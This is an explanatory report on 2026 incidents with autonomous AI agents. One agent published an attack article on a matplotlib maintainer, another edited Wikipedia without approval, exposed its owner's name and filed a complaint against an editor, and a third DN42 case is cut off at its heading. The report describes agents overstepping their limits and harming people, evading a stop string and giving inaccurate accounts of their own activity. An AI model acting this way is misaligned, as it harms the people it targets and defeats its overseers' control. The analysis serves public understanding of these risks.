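The agent published an apology titled "Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned", which The Register dates to Wednesday 11 February. It admitted that it had "crossed a line" and broken the project's code of conduct. It promised to apologise in the pull request, read project guidelines more carefully and keep its comments to the work rather than the people.

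The Register could not tell whether the agent or its owner had written the apology. Even if the agent wrote it, an apology made in reply to criticism is weak evidence of a change, and the agent's later behaviour is better evidence. Shambaugh's fourth post notes that the agent made no other attacks, which is consistent with its promise, but the agent left the attack online.

The Register reported that someone had taken the article down, but it did not know who. This appears to be a mistake, because Mossdorf found the article still online several days later, and Shambaugh also wrote that it stayed up after the apology. The reporter may have followed a dead link, since the agent had saved the article in two places on its site and had trouble getting the address right. Removing the article would have taken the agent no more skill than publishing it. Because it stayed up, anyone who searched for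 Shambaugh could find the accusations without seeing the apology.

The agent also kept sending code to other projects. Willison (2026) noted on 12 February that its account was still active across several of them, and Shambaugh wrote in a third post the following week that the agent was still trying to submit changes and blogging about its experiences. To keep its promise to read guidelines more carefully, the agent would have had to check before each submission whether the project wanted code from agents. No published source examines whether it did.

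### The effect on Shambaugh

Shambaugh wrote that he could handle a blog post and found angry AI agents "almost endearing". But he thought "the appropriate emotional response is terror", mainly because of what might follow. A person who came across the article would probably be puzzled and might ask him about it or look up the original discussion, but an AI system might not. He imagined an employer asking ChatGPT to review his job application and getting a summary that called him a prejudiced hypocrite.

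From his impression of the comments he read online, Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked to the agent's blog rather than to his own account or the full discussion. He attributed this to effective writing and the effort of checking every claim. Some of those commenters may have agreed with the agent that a project should take good code from anyone, without believing what it had written about him. Still, it is plausible that people sided with the agent more often where its blog was linked, because its version left out most of the reasons for the refusal.

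Ars Technica, a technology news site, published an article covering the attack that contained quotations Shambaugh had never written. His blog blocks AI programs from copying its text, and he guessed that a chatbot had made up the quotations when it could not open the page. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reported that the site had withdrawn the article. Ars Technica admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations, and its senior AI reporter apologised. Shambaugh complained that the retraction was so vague that some readers thought the attack itself had not happened.

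He later wrote that the affair had upended his life, but he expected no lasting damage because he had been able to respond quickly and most public reaction was supportive.

In his third post he wrote that "the next thousand people won't be ready" and explained why he thought they would fare worse. When the article appeared, he knew an AI agent had written it. Someone who didn't know could have taken 1,100 hostile words based on research into their life for the work of an obsessive who might turn up at their door. He had experimented with AI agents on his own computer and had been following OpenClaw, so he understood roughly what he was dealing with. He had also been careful about what he published under his real name, had removed his details from the companies that sell personal data, and had frozen his credit reports. He could also spend hours that same day writing a reply.

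This seems right about most of his advantages, though the last one may matter most. His reply reached a large audience partly because the story was new. Someone in the same position a year later, with an equally good reply, might find few readers.

Shambaugh could report the account to GitHub, but he had no way to find out who owned the agent. GitHub allows automated accounts as long as the account holder accepts responsibility for what the accounts do, but its spokesperson did not tell The Register whether the holder has to answer enquiries. The Register emailed the address on the agent's account and got no reply. Shambaugh called for rules that would identify AI agents and make their operators traceable and liable.

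In the meantime, Shambaugh publicly appealed to the owner, writing that he was not upset, that the owner could contact him anonymously, and that he wanted to know which model the agent used and what its SOUL.md contained. The owner kept the agent running for six days after the attack before coming forward. Shambaugh then asked for the agent to be shut down and asked GitHub to preserve the account as a public record. The account stopped posting.

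## Why the matplotlib agent did it, and what its owner said

In mid-February, an unsigned statement by MJ Rathbun's owner appeared on the agent's blog. Shambaugh had asked anyone who claimed to own the agent to send him a unique code and then post it from one of the agent's accounts. Publishing on the blog requires much the same access, so the statement is unlikely to be an outsider's hoax. However, *The incredibly strange behavior of MJ Rathbun*, a post on the forum of the security company Sysdig, questioned whether the writer was really the operator. It is harder to check whether the statement is true, because most of what it describes happened on a computer that the owner has since deleted.

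### What the owner had set up

The owner called the project "a kind of social experiment" to test whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. Shambaugh quotes the brief as "Find bugs in science-related open source projects. Fix them. Open PRs" (pull requests). The owner probably did not invent this afterwards, because by 12 February the agent, crabby-rathbun, had already written in its GitHub profile, *MJ Rathbun*, that it was looking for "small, well-scoped issues" in computational science.

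The agent had its own accounts and ran on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that kept it away from the owner's personal data. This protected the owner, but not the people the agent wrote to. The owner also switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent did. It is therefore unclear which model wrote the attack.

The owner did very little day to day. They had told the agent to create and manage its own scheduled tasks "for almost everything", including checking for mentions, finding projects, submitting changes and answering comments. They had also told it to build a website and blog often about its work and its dealings on GitHub, so that they could read the blog instead of receiving messages. Their messages to the agent were mostly a few words long, such as "any blog updates?" When the agent reported a comment on one of its pull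 requests, the owner usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me".

The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* attributes the agent's aggression to its character file, SOUL.md, but its ordinary instructions explain at least as much. The agent had to blog about its dealings on GitHub, including any setbacks, and Shambaugh had just caused one. OpenClaw's default rules at the time required an agent to ask before posting publicly, but this owner had told the agent to stop asking. The owner had therefore ordered public posts about maintainers and arranged not to see them first. If the owner's statement is true, they had not ordered an attack on a person and did not foresee the article.

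### The owner's reaction

The owner denied telling the agent to attack Shambaugh and denied reading the article before it went online. Between the two denials, the owner wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which is almost certainly missing a "not", since it otherwise contradicts the sentences around it. The owner said they did not know why the agent had responded to Shambaugh's comment with a "takedown" post.

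When the agent reported that people were reacting badly to the link it had posted, the owner replied, "you should act more professional". "That was it", the owner wrote in their statement. They left the article online and the agent running for six more days, so they were tolerating the article by then, whether or not they had intended it. They never explained why. Shambaugh thinks the owner was too interested in the experiment to end it. Fear of exposure might explain why the owner took so long to come forward, but not why the agent kept running, since they could have stopped it without telling anyone.

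The owner's apology, quoted in The Decoder, was conditional: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." Shambaugh had already published three long posts about the harm, and he called the apology half-hearted.

The agent then published a last post about its own configuration, *My Internals – Before The Lights Go Out*, and shut down. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* quotes a notice on the agent's GitHub profile. According to the notice, the agent would "cease all activity indefinitely", and its owner was deleting the virtual machine and the rented server, "rendering internal structure unrecoverable". The notice also included a farewell to the agent: "We had good intentions, but things just didn't work out."

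Shambaugh had asked for the agent to be stopped, which didn't require wiping the server. Wiping it probably destroyed the session transcripts, the best evidence of what the owner had or hadn't told the agent.

### The lines in SOUL.md

The owner published the agent's SOUL.md with the statement, and much of the file's wording has an identifiable source. Skills421's *interview with creator of openclaw* includes a copy of OpenClaw's default file from February 2026, and the agent's file follows its structure and keeps some of its sentences. Other lines resemble the "Molty prompt" in OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide*. Owners can paste this prompt into a chat to make an agent rewrite its file in a blunter style.

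| Subject | Default file | MJ Rathbun's file | Molty prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | "You're becoming someone" | "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" | Nothing similar |
| Opinions | May disagree and have preferences | "Have strong opinions"; stop hedging | Nearly the same as the agent's file |
| Criticism | Nothing similar | "Call things out", but "charm over cruelty" | Nearly the same as the agent's file |
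| Opposition | Nothing similar | "Don't stand down"; "Push back when necessary" | Nothing similar |
| Free speech | Nothing similar | "Champion Free Speech" | Nothing similar |
| Public actions | Be careful; when in doubt, ask first | Nothing | Delete rules that sound "corporate" |
| Limits | Keep private things private | "Don't be an asshole. Don't leak private shit. Everything else is fair game." | Nothing similar |

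The agent's file shares wording with the Molty prompt, as well as opinions. The prompt has "If I'm about to do something dumb, say so", and the agent's file has "If you're about to do something dumb, I'll say so", which is how a model might turn an owner's instruction into a rule about itself. The prompt also dictates a line about being an assistant "you'd actually want to talk to at 2am", and the agent's file describes "a coding agent you'd actually want to use for your projects". The owner probably pasted in this prompt or an earlier version of it. This isn't certain, because the only known copy of the guide was made in May 2026. But a note above the prompt corrects a file name that had turned into a web link, which suggests that the text had circulated elsewhere, perhaps on a social network, before it reached the guide.

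If so, the rewrite may have mattered most because it removed warnings about acting publicly. The prompt tells the model to delete any rule that "could appear in an employee handbook". In its earlier wording, OpenClaw's default file told the agent to be careful with "emails, tweets, anything public" and added, "When in doubt, ask before acting externally." Both warnings sound like an employee handbook, and MJ Rathbun's file contains neither. An owner who only wanted a less boring agent could have deleted them without noticing. By November 2026, OpenClaw had narrowed the default rule to checking before public actions "nobody asked for". Since this owner had asked for blog posts, even the newer rule might not have stopped the article.

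Neither the default file nor the Molty prompt accounts for the three lines that commentators have blamed most.

The line "Don't stand down" fits the attack best. It continues, "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you", so the agent had text that described opposition as bullying before any maintainer had refused anything. The line applies only "if you're right", but that condition didn't restrain the agent, because it took a benchmark showing a 36% improvement as proof that it was right about everything else.

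The "God" line plausibly contributed to the article. Language models tend to write what suits the character they have been given, and a supreme programmer would likely resent a volunteer turning down its code. Such a character might also compare its percentage with Shambaugh's smaller one, as the article does.

The free-speech line is harder to connect to the agent's post. A right to speak doesn't oblige anyone to publish, and nobody had tried to silence the agent, which was complaining about discrimination and gatekeeping. The line may have made publishing seem more admirable, but the agent was already going to publish because it had been ordered to blog.

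The file also contained a rule that the agent broke, "Don't be an asshole", under the heading "The Only Real Rule". But the rule is vague, and it follows several lines praising behaviour that many people would call being an asshole. A model could have classed the article as pushing back or calling things out. The rule about private information is more specific, and the agent seems to have followed it, since the information it used about Shambaugh was publicly available.

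The agent also ignored the instruction "Brevity is mandatory" when it wrote 1,100 words. Commentators who explain the attack by quoting the file tend to choose lines that fit their explanation. The agent disregarded at least two others, so the file cannot have simply determined its behaviour.

Shambaugh was struck mainly by how ordinary the file was. Getting a model to misbehave often takes a jailbreak, an elaborate prompt designed to get around its safety training, and the file contains none. 12 Grams of Carbon's *Tech Things*, a newsletter that reproduces parts of the statement, named the "God" and free-speech lines as possible causes of the agent's behavior, but described the file as "a very tame configuration" because nobody had told the agent to be malicious.

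A reader of Shambaugh's blog, who was building a competing agent program, pointed out the flaw in the design: all the safety rules were in a text file, and nothing enforced them. A separate approval step would have held the article back until someone approved it, but an owner who writes "dont ask me" would probably have approved it without reading it.

### How the file could have drifted

According to the statement in 12 Grams of Carbon, the published version of SOUL.md "has evolved over time by MJ Rathbun". The file still contained the default text inviting the agent to revise it.

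An agent might start with the default line "Have opinions", spend an afternoon arguing with other agents on Moltbook, and then change the line to "Have strong opinions" because that seems to describe how it has been behaving. Its next session would begin with the new line but no memory of the argument. The model would then write more forcefully, get a more hostile response and add a sentence about not backing down. Each edit is small and makes sense given the file at the time. No one has to intend the final version, and the agent has nothing to compare it with except the file itself. The same process could make an agent milder, depending on the starting text and what the agent reads.

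Agents often edit their files. Bau Lab's *How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (2026) counted 707 edits to text files by three OpenClaw agents over 22 days, about eleven per agent per day. That total includes edits to essays and daily logs, so it doesn't show how often the agents edited the files that shape their character. MJ Rathbun's account was about ten days old when the agent published the attack, so it would have had time to make many changes.

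The owner could not say when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" entered the file or which model had added them. The owner suspected Moltbook, where the agent had spent time early on, yet wrote elsewhere in the statement that "in the beginning I didn't connect it to moltbook". This may be another typo, but as written it weakens the only explanation they offered for the drift.

Dated copies of the file would have answered the question. Shambaugh asked for the file's history before the owner came forward, but none has appeared. The agent's last post contains a copy that matches the owner's except for several missing lines at the end. This is weak confirmation because the owner could write to the same blog. Both copies also date from the same week, so they don't show what earlier versions contained.

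The version of the file that the owner published dates from about a week after the attack, so the agent could have edited it in the meantime. Many people had told the agent that it was wrong, and it would not be surprising if it had added "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you" that week. If it did, the line that seems to best explain the attack was a result of the attack.

A person probably typed "Your a scientific programming God!" and "1st ammendment", because models rarely make such mistakes. "Don't stand down" contains no errors, so either a person or the agent could have written it. The file also included a rule that the agent inform its user of any changes. The owner mentions no such notices, but the agent may have ignored that rule as it ignored others, and the owner had arranged to receive as few messages as possible.

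### Shambaugh's three explanations

In his fourth post, Shambaugh gave odds for three accounts of how the article came about:

- **The agent acted on its own (75%).** The owner did not order, read or approve the article. Shambaugh divides this into two versions. In one, the owner wrote a combative file and carelessly let it run. In the other, the file became combative through the agent's own edits. He thinks the truth is somewhere between them.
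- **The owner directed the attack (20%).** The owner told the agent to write it, or saw it coming and approved.
- **A human posed as an agent (5%).** A person wrote the article, or produced it by prompting a chatbot by hand.

The odds are his personal judgement, not the result of a calculation.

The best evidence against a human impostor is that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, which no single person would do. After Shambaugh asked for help with the forensics, Robert Lehmann showed him how to extract the activity data from GitHub, and Shambaugh collected and published a fuller set. He also tried to analyse the times of day, but much of the activity was replies to other people, so the result seemed to reflect when they were awake.

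The activity record is less informative about the article, which appeared eight hours into the stretch. A person can easily stay at a keyboard for eight hours and then leave an agent running for the other 51. If the owner sent the agent a private message during those eight hours, it would not appear on GitHub. So the record makes the third explanation very unlikely but does little to help distinguish the first from the second.

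The writing style is good evidence that a model wrote the attack and a person wrote the owner's statement, but it doesn't show whether the owner ordered the attack, because a model would have used the same style either way. The agent's posts have the usual marks of AI text, such as frequent dashes, bold type, lists and short questions that introduce the next point. They were around a thousand words each, came one after another and contained invented facts. The owner's statement rambles and has spelling mistakes. Shambaugh also noticed that it uses curly apostrophes where the agent's posts use straight ones, which suggests that the owner typed it in a word processor and pasted it in.

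Shambaugh cites two pieces of evidence for the impostor theory: the lack of any earlier attack of this kind, and a Tsinghua University study that estimated that humans posing as agents produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook. He notes that the figure may include people who merely prompted their agents. It is also a poor guide to an account that regularly submitted patches to chemistry software, because posing as an agent was part of Moltbook's appeal.

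Between the first two explanations, the evidence is mostly about motive and conduct:

- **Publicity.** Nobody had much reason to expect that an article about a closed pull request would attract wide attention. Someone did create a cryptocurrency named RATHBUN, but only an hour or two after the story took off on the forum Hacker News. Shambaugh suspects strangers, and the timing supports him.
- **No second attack.** The agent apologised and did not attack anyone else. A troll who had just had such a success would probably have tried again, although one who was frightened by the reaction would not.
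- **The article stayed online.** Shambaugh takes this as a sign that no owner was present. By the owner's own account, however, the agent had told them about the negative feedback and they had answered. They were aware of the trouble and left the article up, which is compatible with either explanation.
- **The agent's own comment.** Before the owner came forward, the agent wrote on GitHub that it had received guidance to "work out issues with maintainers" only after the incident. In his third post, Shambaugh advised against relying on this comment, because in it the agent also named itself as the one who had deployed it. His fourth post nevertheless lists it as evidence of autonomy. The earlier assessment seems the better one. The comment also mentions an instruction not to waste tokens (the units of text that owners pay for) on arguing, so either the agent made that up or the owner at some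 point said more than "you should act more professional".

### The case for doubt

Willison thought the attack looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do on its own, but pointed out that it is trivial to prompt an agent to do such things while staying in full control. One short private message would have been enough. A reader commenting on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026) noted that nobody can know the agent was autonomous without seeing the prompt. Only the owner could have shown the prompts, but the owner published a character file and a recollection and then deleted the server. If the transcripts would have cleared the owner, the owner had a strong reason to keep them.

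Sceptics can add that the owner has an obvious interest in playing down their part, cannot be questioned because they are anonymous, and contradicts themselves about Moltbook. Most agents studied so far were also rather passive when left alone. Another reader of Shambaugh's blog found the article too different in tone from the agent's other posts, and suggested that the owner was using the agent as a character in a role-play. On this view, the owner identified with the character, took it personally when the character was refused for what it was, and used the agent to get revenge anonymously.

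These objections are serious, but some have innocent answers. An owner might panic and delete everything if angry people were looking for them, since a server holds login details and payment records as well as transcripts. Unlike the passive agents, which were left alone, this one had scheduled tasks and orders to submit code, answer comments and blog. The role-play theory explains the tone, but a model can also change its tone abruptly when a rejection appears in its context, particularly if its character file includes an instruction not to stand down.

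The owner may also have approved a response without knowing what it would be, a possibility that falls between Shambaugh's first two explanations. The owner says the agent used to report comments on its pull requests, and that they usually told it to respond without asking. The agent may have reported Shambaugh's closing comment in the same way, and the owner may have typed "respond how you want" without opening the link. That would fit everything in the owner's statement, including the claim that they neither ordered nor read the article. It seems at least as likely as an attack in which the owner played no part, though nobody can check without the transcripts.

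Shambaugh told the sceptics that whether the owner directed the attack matters less than they think. If the owner did, anyone can now use an agent to research and defame a stranger cheaply, with little risk of being traced. If the agent acted unprompted, software attacked a person who stood in its way. He expects both kinds of attack in future. In his reply to the owner, however, which 12 Grams of Carbon reproduces, he took the owner's statement at face value and called unprompted behaviour the worse case, because if random drift can produce an attack, people who want one can produce attacks in bulk.

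He is right about the harm to the target, since the accusations would be just as false and just as easy to find under the target's name whoever had the idea. Blame doesn't depend entirely on who had the idea either. When several Slashdot commenters argued about whether the agent was a puppet, one replied that people are responsible for what the software they run does in either case, much as they are for their dogs.

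Whether the owner ordered the attack matters more for prevention. Tracing and punishing owners would deter someone who orders an attack, but it would do less about an owner who never imagined one. In that case, it would help more if the software kept its warnings about public actions when someone asked for a livelier personality, and if it showed the owner any post naming a private individual before publishing it. If the owner did order the attack, the best-known example of an agent acting against its owner's intent is actually an ordinary case of harassment with a new tool.

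## The Wikipedia editing agent, March 2026

TomWikiAssist, or Tom for short, was an OpenClaw agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude and edited the English-language Wikipedia until volunteer editors blocked it. It then complained about one of the editors, published the name of its own owner, and wrote about the dispute on its blog and on Moltbook. The blog posts came a month after the matplotlib agent, also an OpenClaw agent, attacked the maintainer who had refused its code.

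In this case the owner, Bryan Jacobs, spoke under his own name. He is chief technology officer of Covexent, a company that sells AI-based financial modelling. He answered questions for 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, which broke the story, and the journalist Bill Adair interviewed him for Nieman Lab, a site about journalism. Wikipedia also keeps a public record of edits, so there is little dispute about what the account did, but how much of it Jacobs wanted is less clear.

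### What Jacobs asked for

Jacobs heard of OpenClaw in January 2026, when a friend sent him a link to Moltbook, and he set up an agent without knowing what to do with it. He recalled asking it at some point whether Wikipedia had a page on the Kurzweil–Kapor Turing test, a wager between inventor Ray Kurzweil and software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor on whether a computer could pass for a human by 2029. The agent said no, and Jacobs replied, "Why don't you create one or edit one?" The agent looked into it and reported that it would need a user account, which required an email address. Jacobs set up the email and told it to figure out the rest.

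Jacobs recalled telling the agent to write whatever it found interesting, and he admitted, "I have no idea really what that means." One of the articles was about holonic manufacturing, a way of organising factories that he had never heard of. The agent told him that the idea came from Moltbook. He gave 404 Media a more purposeful reason for the project. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026) quotes him as saying there was "a bunch of important stuff missing from wikipedia", and he thought the agent could do a decent job of adding it.

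Jacobs had therefore asked for the editing, but approved none of the articles. Since the instructions let the agent write about whatever interested it, Jacobs can't easily say that it chose the wrong subject.

TomWikiAssist, the agent, described the arrangement in much the same way in its 12 March blog post, *The Interrogation*: "Bryan set a general direction; the specific articles were my choices." It added that Jacobs had not reviewed the edits and had learned about them when the editors did. This is only weak confirmation, because Jacobs could write to the agent's files and tell it what to post.

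The post names three articles that the agent "chose": Long Bets, Constitutional AI and Scalable Oversight. Long Bets is the website that hosts the Kurzweil–Kapor wager, so that subject probably came from Jacobs's own question. Constitutional AI is a method Anthropic developed for training Claude, and scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. A model asked to find something interesting has to start from its context and training, where these subjects were readily available.

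### Why the editors blocked it

The account began editing in the first week of March. The Wikipedian's newsletter article *TomWikiAssist*, which has the fullest timeline of the case, describes the Long Bets entry as a competent summary that would pass a casual review but not an expert one. On 6 March, volunteers who check new articles flagged the agent's writing as AI-generated. When they raised this with the agent, it replied that it was an AI built with Claude and OpenClaw.

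It also added a notice to its user page, taking "responsibility for verifying the accuracy and sourcing of all content I add". According to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026), the agent claimed to check every citation against databases of scholarly papers. This check can confirm that a paper exists, but someone still has to read the paper to see whether it supports the sentence citing it.

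An editor then blocked the account indefinitely because it was an unapproved bot. Wikipedia allows bots, but each one needs approval and human supervision. The operator describes the bot's task in a public request, and experienced volunteers decide whether to allow it, usually after a trial. This works well for a program with one fixed job, such as undoing vandalism. It seems hard to describe or test a task as open-ended as Jacobs's "whatever you found interesting".

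The agent may have come across the rule before it started. Jacobs recalls that it told him what it would need "to create a bot account", but he mentions only the user account and the email address. Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia's AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026) reports that the agent later said it hadn't applied because the approval process was slow, though any agent's account of its own motives is weak evidence. Nothing indicates that Jacobs told it to skip approval. He seems to have left that, and everything else after the email address, to the agent.

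In its blog post, the agent called the block fair: "I hadn't filed for approval, I was editing at scale, I got blocked." Elsewhere, in a passage Gizmodo quotes, it complained that it had "been editing for weeks" before anyone objected. By The Wikipedian's dates, it had been editing for less than a week. The Wikipedian also disputes the scale, saying the account kept to the pace and volume of a human editor. An agent's text can evidently be wrong about simple facts, such as how long it has been editing, let alone about its motives.

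### The rules on AI-written articles

The block came two weeks before Wikipedia banned AI-written text. In early March a narrower guideline applied, which editors had adopted on 24 November 2025. It said that large language models "should not be used to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Tom's new articles broke this guideline, but its changes to existing articles did not. The bot rule covered both because it concerns who or what is editing.

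On 20 March, editors accepted a broader rule that "the use of LLMs to generate or rewrite article content is prohibited," as quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues (2026) list two exceptions in *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints*, a column in Wikipedia's own newspaper. Editors may use a model to copy-edit their own writing, and to help translate an article into English from another edition of Wikipedia. Quartz adds that translators must know the original language well enough to check the result. Malwarebytes wrongly dates the ban to March 2025, which makes it look as if the agent ignored it. The ban did not yet exist when the agent was editing.

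Reports of the vote differ. Quartz and Information Age both report 40 to 2, but they may not be independent, since Information Age credits 404 Media. A count of 44 to 2 has also circulated. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, writes only that more than 40 editors took part, which fits both figures. The 40 to 2 count is better sourced, but the difference hardly matters because Wikipedia's editors settle such questions by judging whether a discussion has reached consensus, and this one clearly had.

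The agent's case was recent when the editors decided on the new rule, but it probably did not bring the rule about. They had been discussing AI agents since mid-February, in a thread that drew more than 140 comments. Some thought the existing rule against "bot-like editing" already covered agents. Others replied that the old rule was written for fast, high-volume programs, and that an agent can cause trouble without editing quickly or in bulk.

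Ilyas Lebleu, who edits as Chaotic Enby, proposed the new guideline and, according to the agent's blog, was also the administrator who had blocked Tom. Lebleu told Adair that "an AI agent can just run wild 24 hours per day" and could cause far more disruption than a human editor with the same tools. Lebleu also thought opinion had shifted since earlier attempts at a rule, which had divided editors. Bluerasberry and colleagues quote Lebleu as saying that "holdouts of cautious optimism" were "turning to genuine worry".

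### The owner's name and the complaint

Every Wikipedia account has a talk page where other editors can leave messages, and a blocked account can usually still post on its own talk page. A few days after the block, Lebleu asked the agent on its talk page what its purpose was, in case it was still running. The agent answered at length the next day and gave Jacobs's full name.

The Wikipedian says nobody had asked for the name. In *The Interrogation*, the agent lists "Is there a human behind this, and if so, who are they?" among the editors' questions but doesn't give their order, and some may have come after it had answered. The Wikipedian's account is more reliable because it draws on the talk page itself.

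The disclosure is easy to explain. An OpenClaw agent's notes usually include information about its owner, and being asked about its purpose can lead it to say who set it up and why. OpenClaw's default character file included an instruction to keep private things private, but it is unclear whether Tom's file still had that line, and a model might not treat its owner's name as private anyway.

Wikipedia has a strict rule against revealing an editor's real identity, but the rule is written for cases in which one person exposes another. The Wikipedian asks whether any human is responsible when an agent does it, and whether it matters if the name is correct. Jacobs confirmed later in March that the agent was his, but the editors could not have known that when the name appeared on the talk page. A model can invent a name as easily as a citation, and if this one had, a stranger would have been blamed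 for the edits.

After the disclosure, an editor tried to stop the agent, and the agent responded with a section headed partly "Conduct concerns". It cited Wikipedia's rules in the manner of an experienced editor:

- **Civility.** The editor had called it a "clanker", an insulting word for a robot.
- **Harassment.** The attempt to stop it was "targeted interference" with a contributor's ability to take part in a discussion.
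- **Personal attacks.** Requests for its owner's identity amounted to an attack on a private individual.

Because of the block, the agent could not file the complaint on the noticeboard where administrators handle such disputes, so it asked "any uninvolved editor" to consider filing it. Editors then also removed its access to the talk page.

The third charge is odd, since the agent had itself just published the private individual's name. Someone who cared about Jacobs's privacy would have noticed the contradiction, so the model may instead have been reproducing the sort of complaint that blocked editors write. Wikipedia's discussion pages contain years of such complaints, many of which are probably in training data.

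There is no evidence that Jacobs ordered either the disclosure or the complaint. They are the clearest unrequested public actions in the case, and both count as unforeseen. He had told the agent to contribute to Wikipedia, which includes answering other editors, but someone who sets up an email address for an encyclopedia project is unlikely to expect the agent to accuse a volunteer of harassment.

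Editors twice tried to stop the agent with a stop string, a piece of text that makes some Claude models refuse to continue when they read it. The Wikipedian reports that the agent fell silent the first time and carried on the second time. Gizmodo says only that the string didn't work, and the agent wrote that it "doesn't affect my responses". The first silence is hard to interpret because the block followed and nobody asked the agent anything for several days. The editor it had accused later found signs that someone had changed the agent's code between the two attempts.

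If Jacobs made that change in response to the string, he was following the dispute before the agent filed its complaint. He could then have stepped in, and the complaint was probably less of a surprise to him. But OpenClaw agents can edit files on the computers they run on, so the change doesn't prove that he was following the dispute. The Wikipedian contacted the person it believed to be the owner and received no reply before publishing.

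A stop string is a poor substitute for a block because it affects only certain models and depends on software that the agent's owner controls. Wikipedia enforces blocks itself, and they work on any account, whether a person or an agent is using it.

### The blog posts

In *The Interrogation*, the agent mainly complains that editors asked about it and hardly mentioned its edits. Lebleu had wanted to know whether Jacobs told it to edit Wikipedia or it had decided to on its own, which the agent called "a question about agency" rather than a policy question.

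The agent was wrong on this point. The bot rule requires a human to supervise each bot, so editors who find an unapproved one have to ask who is running it and on what instructions. Later in the same post, the agent concedes that looking for a human to hold responsible is "a reasonable thing to want".

The post also leaves out the conduct complaint, as The Wikipedian points out. It mentions that the agent declined to identify Jacobs's accounts on GitHub and LinkedIn, but not that the agent had already volunteered his full name. A reader who saw only the blog would think the agent had been discreet and the editors intrusive.

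The post is much milder than the article about Scott Shambaugh. The agent named two editors by their usernames and called a question from one of them "hostile in framing but not wrong as a question", but it did not research their lives or accuse them of insecurity. It ended plaintively: "The talk page is silent now. I can't reply." Several news outlets reported that the agent was angry or sulking. The post is good evidence that a model can write like an aggrieved contributor, but it provides little evidence of why the agent did so.

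Malwarebytes reports that the agent followed its rule to wait 48 hours before publishing. Such a delay gives a person time to calm down, but an agent that relies on its notes will read the same account of an insult two days later. The delay could have been useful if Jacobs had read a draft in the meantime, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that he did.

The agent also posted on Moltbook to warn other agents about the stop string. According to The Wikipedian, another agent there offered sympathetic advice.

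Jacobs told 404 Media that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about its experience on Wikipedia. Gizmodo took this to mean that the bot was "performing personhood at the behest of its owner", which is more than Jacobs said. He may have asked for a blog post, but not necessarily one that criticised the editors by name. One online commenter claimed that Jacobs had told the agent to keep a public diary, but the remarks by Jacobs that the commenter quotes are about Wikipedia articles and do not mention a diary.

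Jacobs probably did suggest the post. People who run agents as an experiment like them to look independent, so he had little reason to volunteer a detail that made this one look less independent. Most likely, he proposed a post and the model supplied the grievance from its notes on the talk page. If so, the blog was at least partly requested, which makes it a weaker example of an agent acting against its owner's intent than the headlines implied. It is unknown whether his suggestion also covered Moltbook.

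### Jacobs's response

Jacobs defended the experiment. Gizmodo reports that he called the ban an "overreaction" and objected to the stop string and to the editors' efforts to find out who was running the agent. The agent had made the last two objections itself. Either may have taken them from the other, through the agent's posts or Jacobs's messages, though both objections would also occur to anyone on the agent's side of the dispute.

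His interview with Adair was headlined "I was surprised how upset some people got". In a passage quoted in Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026), he said, "It's almost like people were really quite disoriented and terrified by it," and added that he was trying to empathise with them. Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy* summarises his position more bluntly, saying that he didn't see the big deal and thought the community had its head in the sand.

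He has a point about the damage, which was small. The Wikipedian concluded that the agent caused far more drama on its talk page than harm to the encyclopedia. The agent also admitted to being an AI when challenged, but only after volunteers had spotted its writing, and they then had to check whatever else it had added. A block is the usual remedy for an unapproved bot, and it stops the editing while somebody works out what the program is for. In this case, the owner had left that largely up to the program.

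Jacobs never disowned the agent. He gave interviews and argued that the editors were at fault, whereas the matplotlib agent's owner stayed anonymous, apologised conditionally and deleted the server. It is therefore hard to describe even the agent's unrequested acts as against Jacobs's wishes. He had not asked for a harassment complaint, but he took the agent's side once he knew about the dispute. There is no published comment from him on the disclosure of his name, the one act that might have harmed him.

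The editors could deal with Tom quickly because it answered their questions. On 19 March they reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which was making AI-written edits to a range of articles and ignoring warnings. It connected through residential proxies, which hide where traffic comes from by routing it through home internet connections. The account became inactive and editors blocked it. Nobody has identified an owner, so there is no way to tell whether anyone asked for the edits or whether the account was run by an agent.

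The rule of 20 March won't make such accounts much easier to find. According to Quartz, reviewers are told not to act on writing style alone, because some people naturally write like a language model, and to look instead at an account's record and the quality of its content. In September, Wikipedia began warning editors who paste in text with traces of a chatbot, but the warning works inside the visual editor, and an agent may submit its changes by other means. Unapproved agents have kept arriving, and not only from hobbyists. *Wikimedia Detected Activity From OpenAI’s ‘Rogue’ Agents Across Its Platforms* (Gil, 2026) reported unauthorised edits that the Wikimedia Foundation attributed to agents run by OpenAI.

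## The agent that tried to scan a volunteer network, May 2026

The agents on GitHub and Wikipedia mostly took up other people's time. In May 2026, an agent that set out to join and scan DN42, a hobby network run by volunteers, ran up a bill of $6,531.30 for its own owner in about a day. The agent posted as JertLinc3522 and called its owner JertLinc.

*AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) is the first-hand account, published on 13 May with chat logs. Lan Tian runs a network in DN42 and watched the episode from there. Outsiders cannot easily check the account because, as Logan Kelly points out on the blog of the software vendor Waxell, the agent's original request and the owner's later email either require a sign-in or are missing from the public archive. The case therefore depends on Lan Tian's account and on what JertLinc said.

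### What the agent asked for

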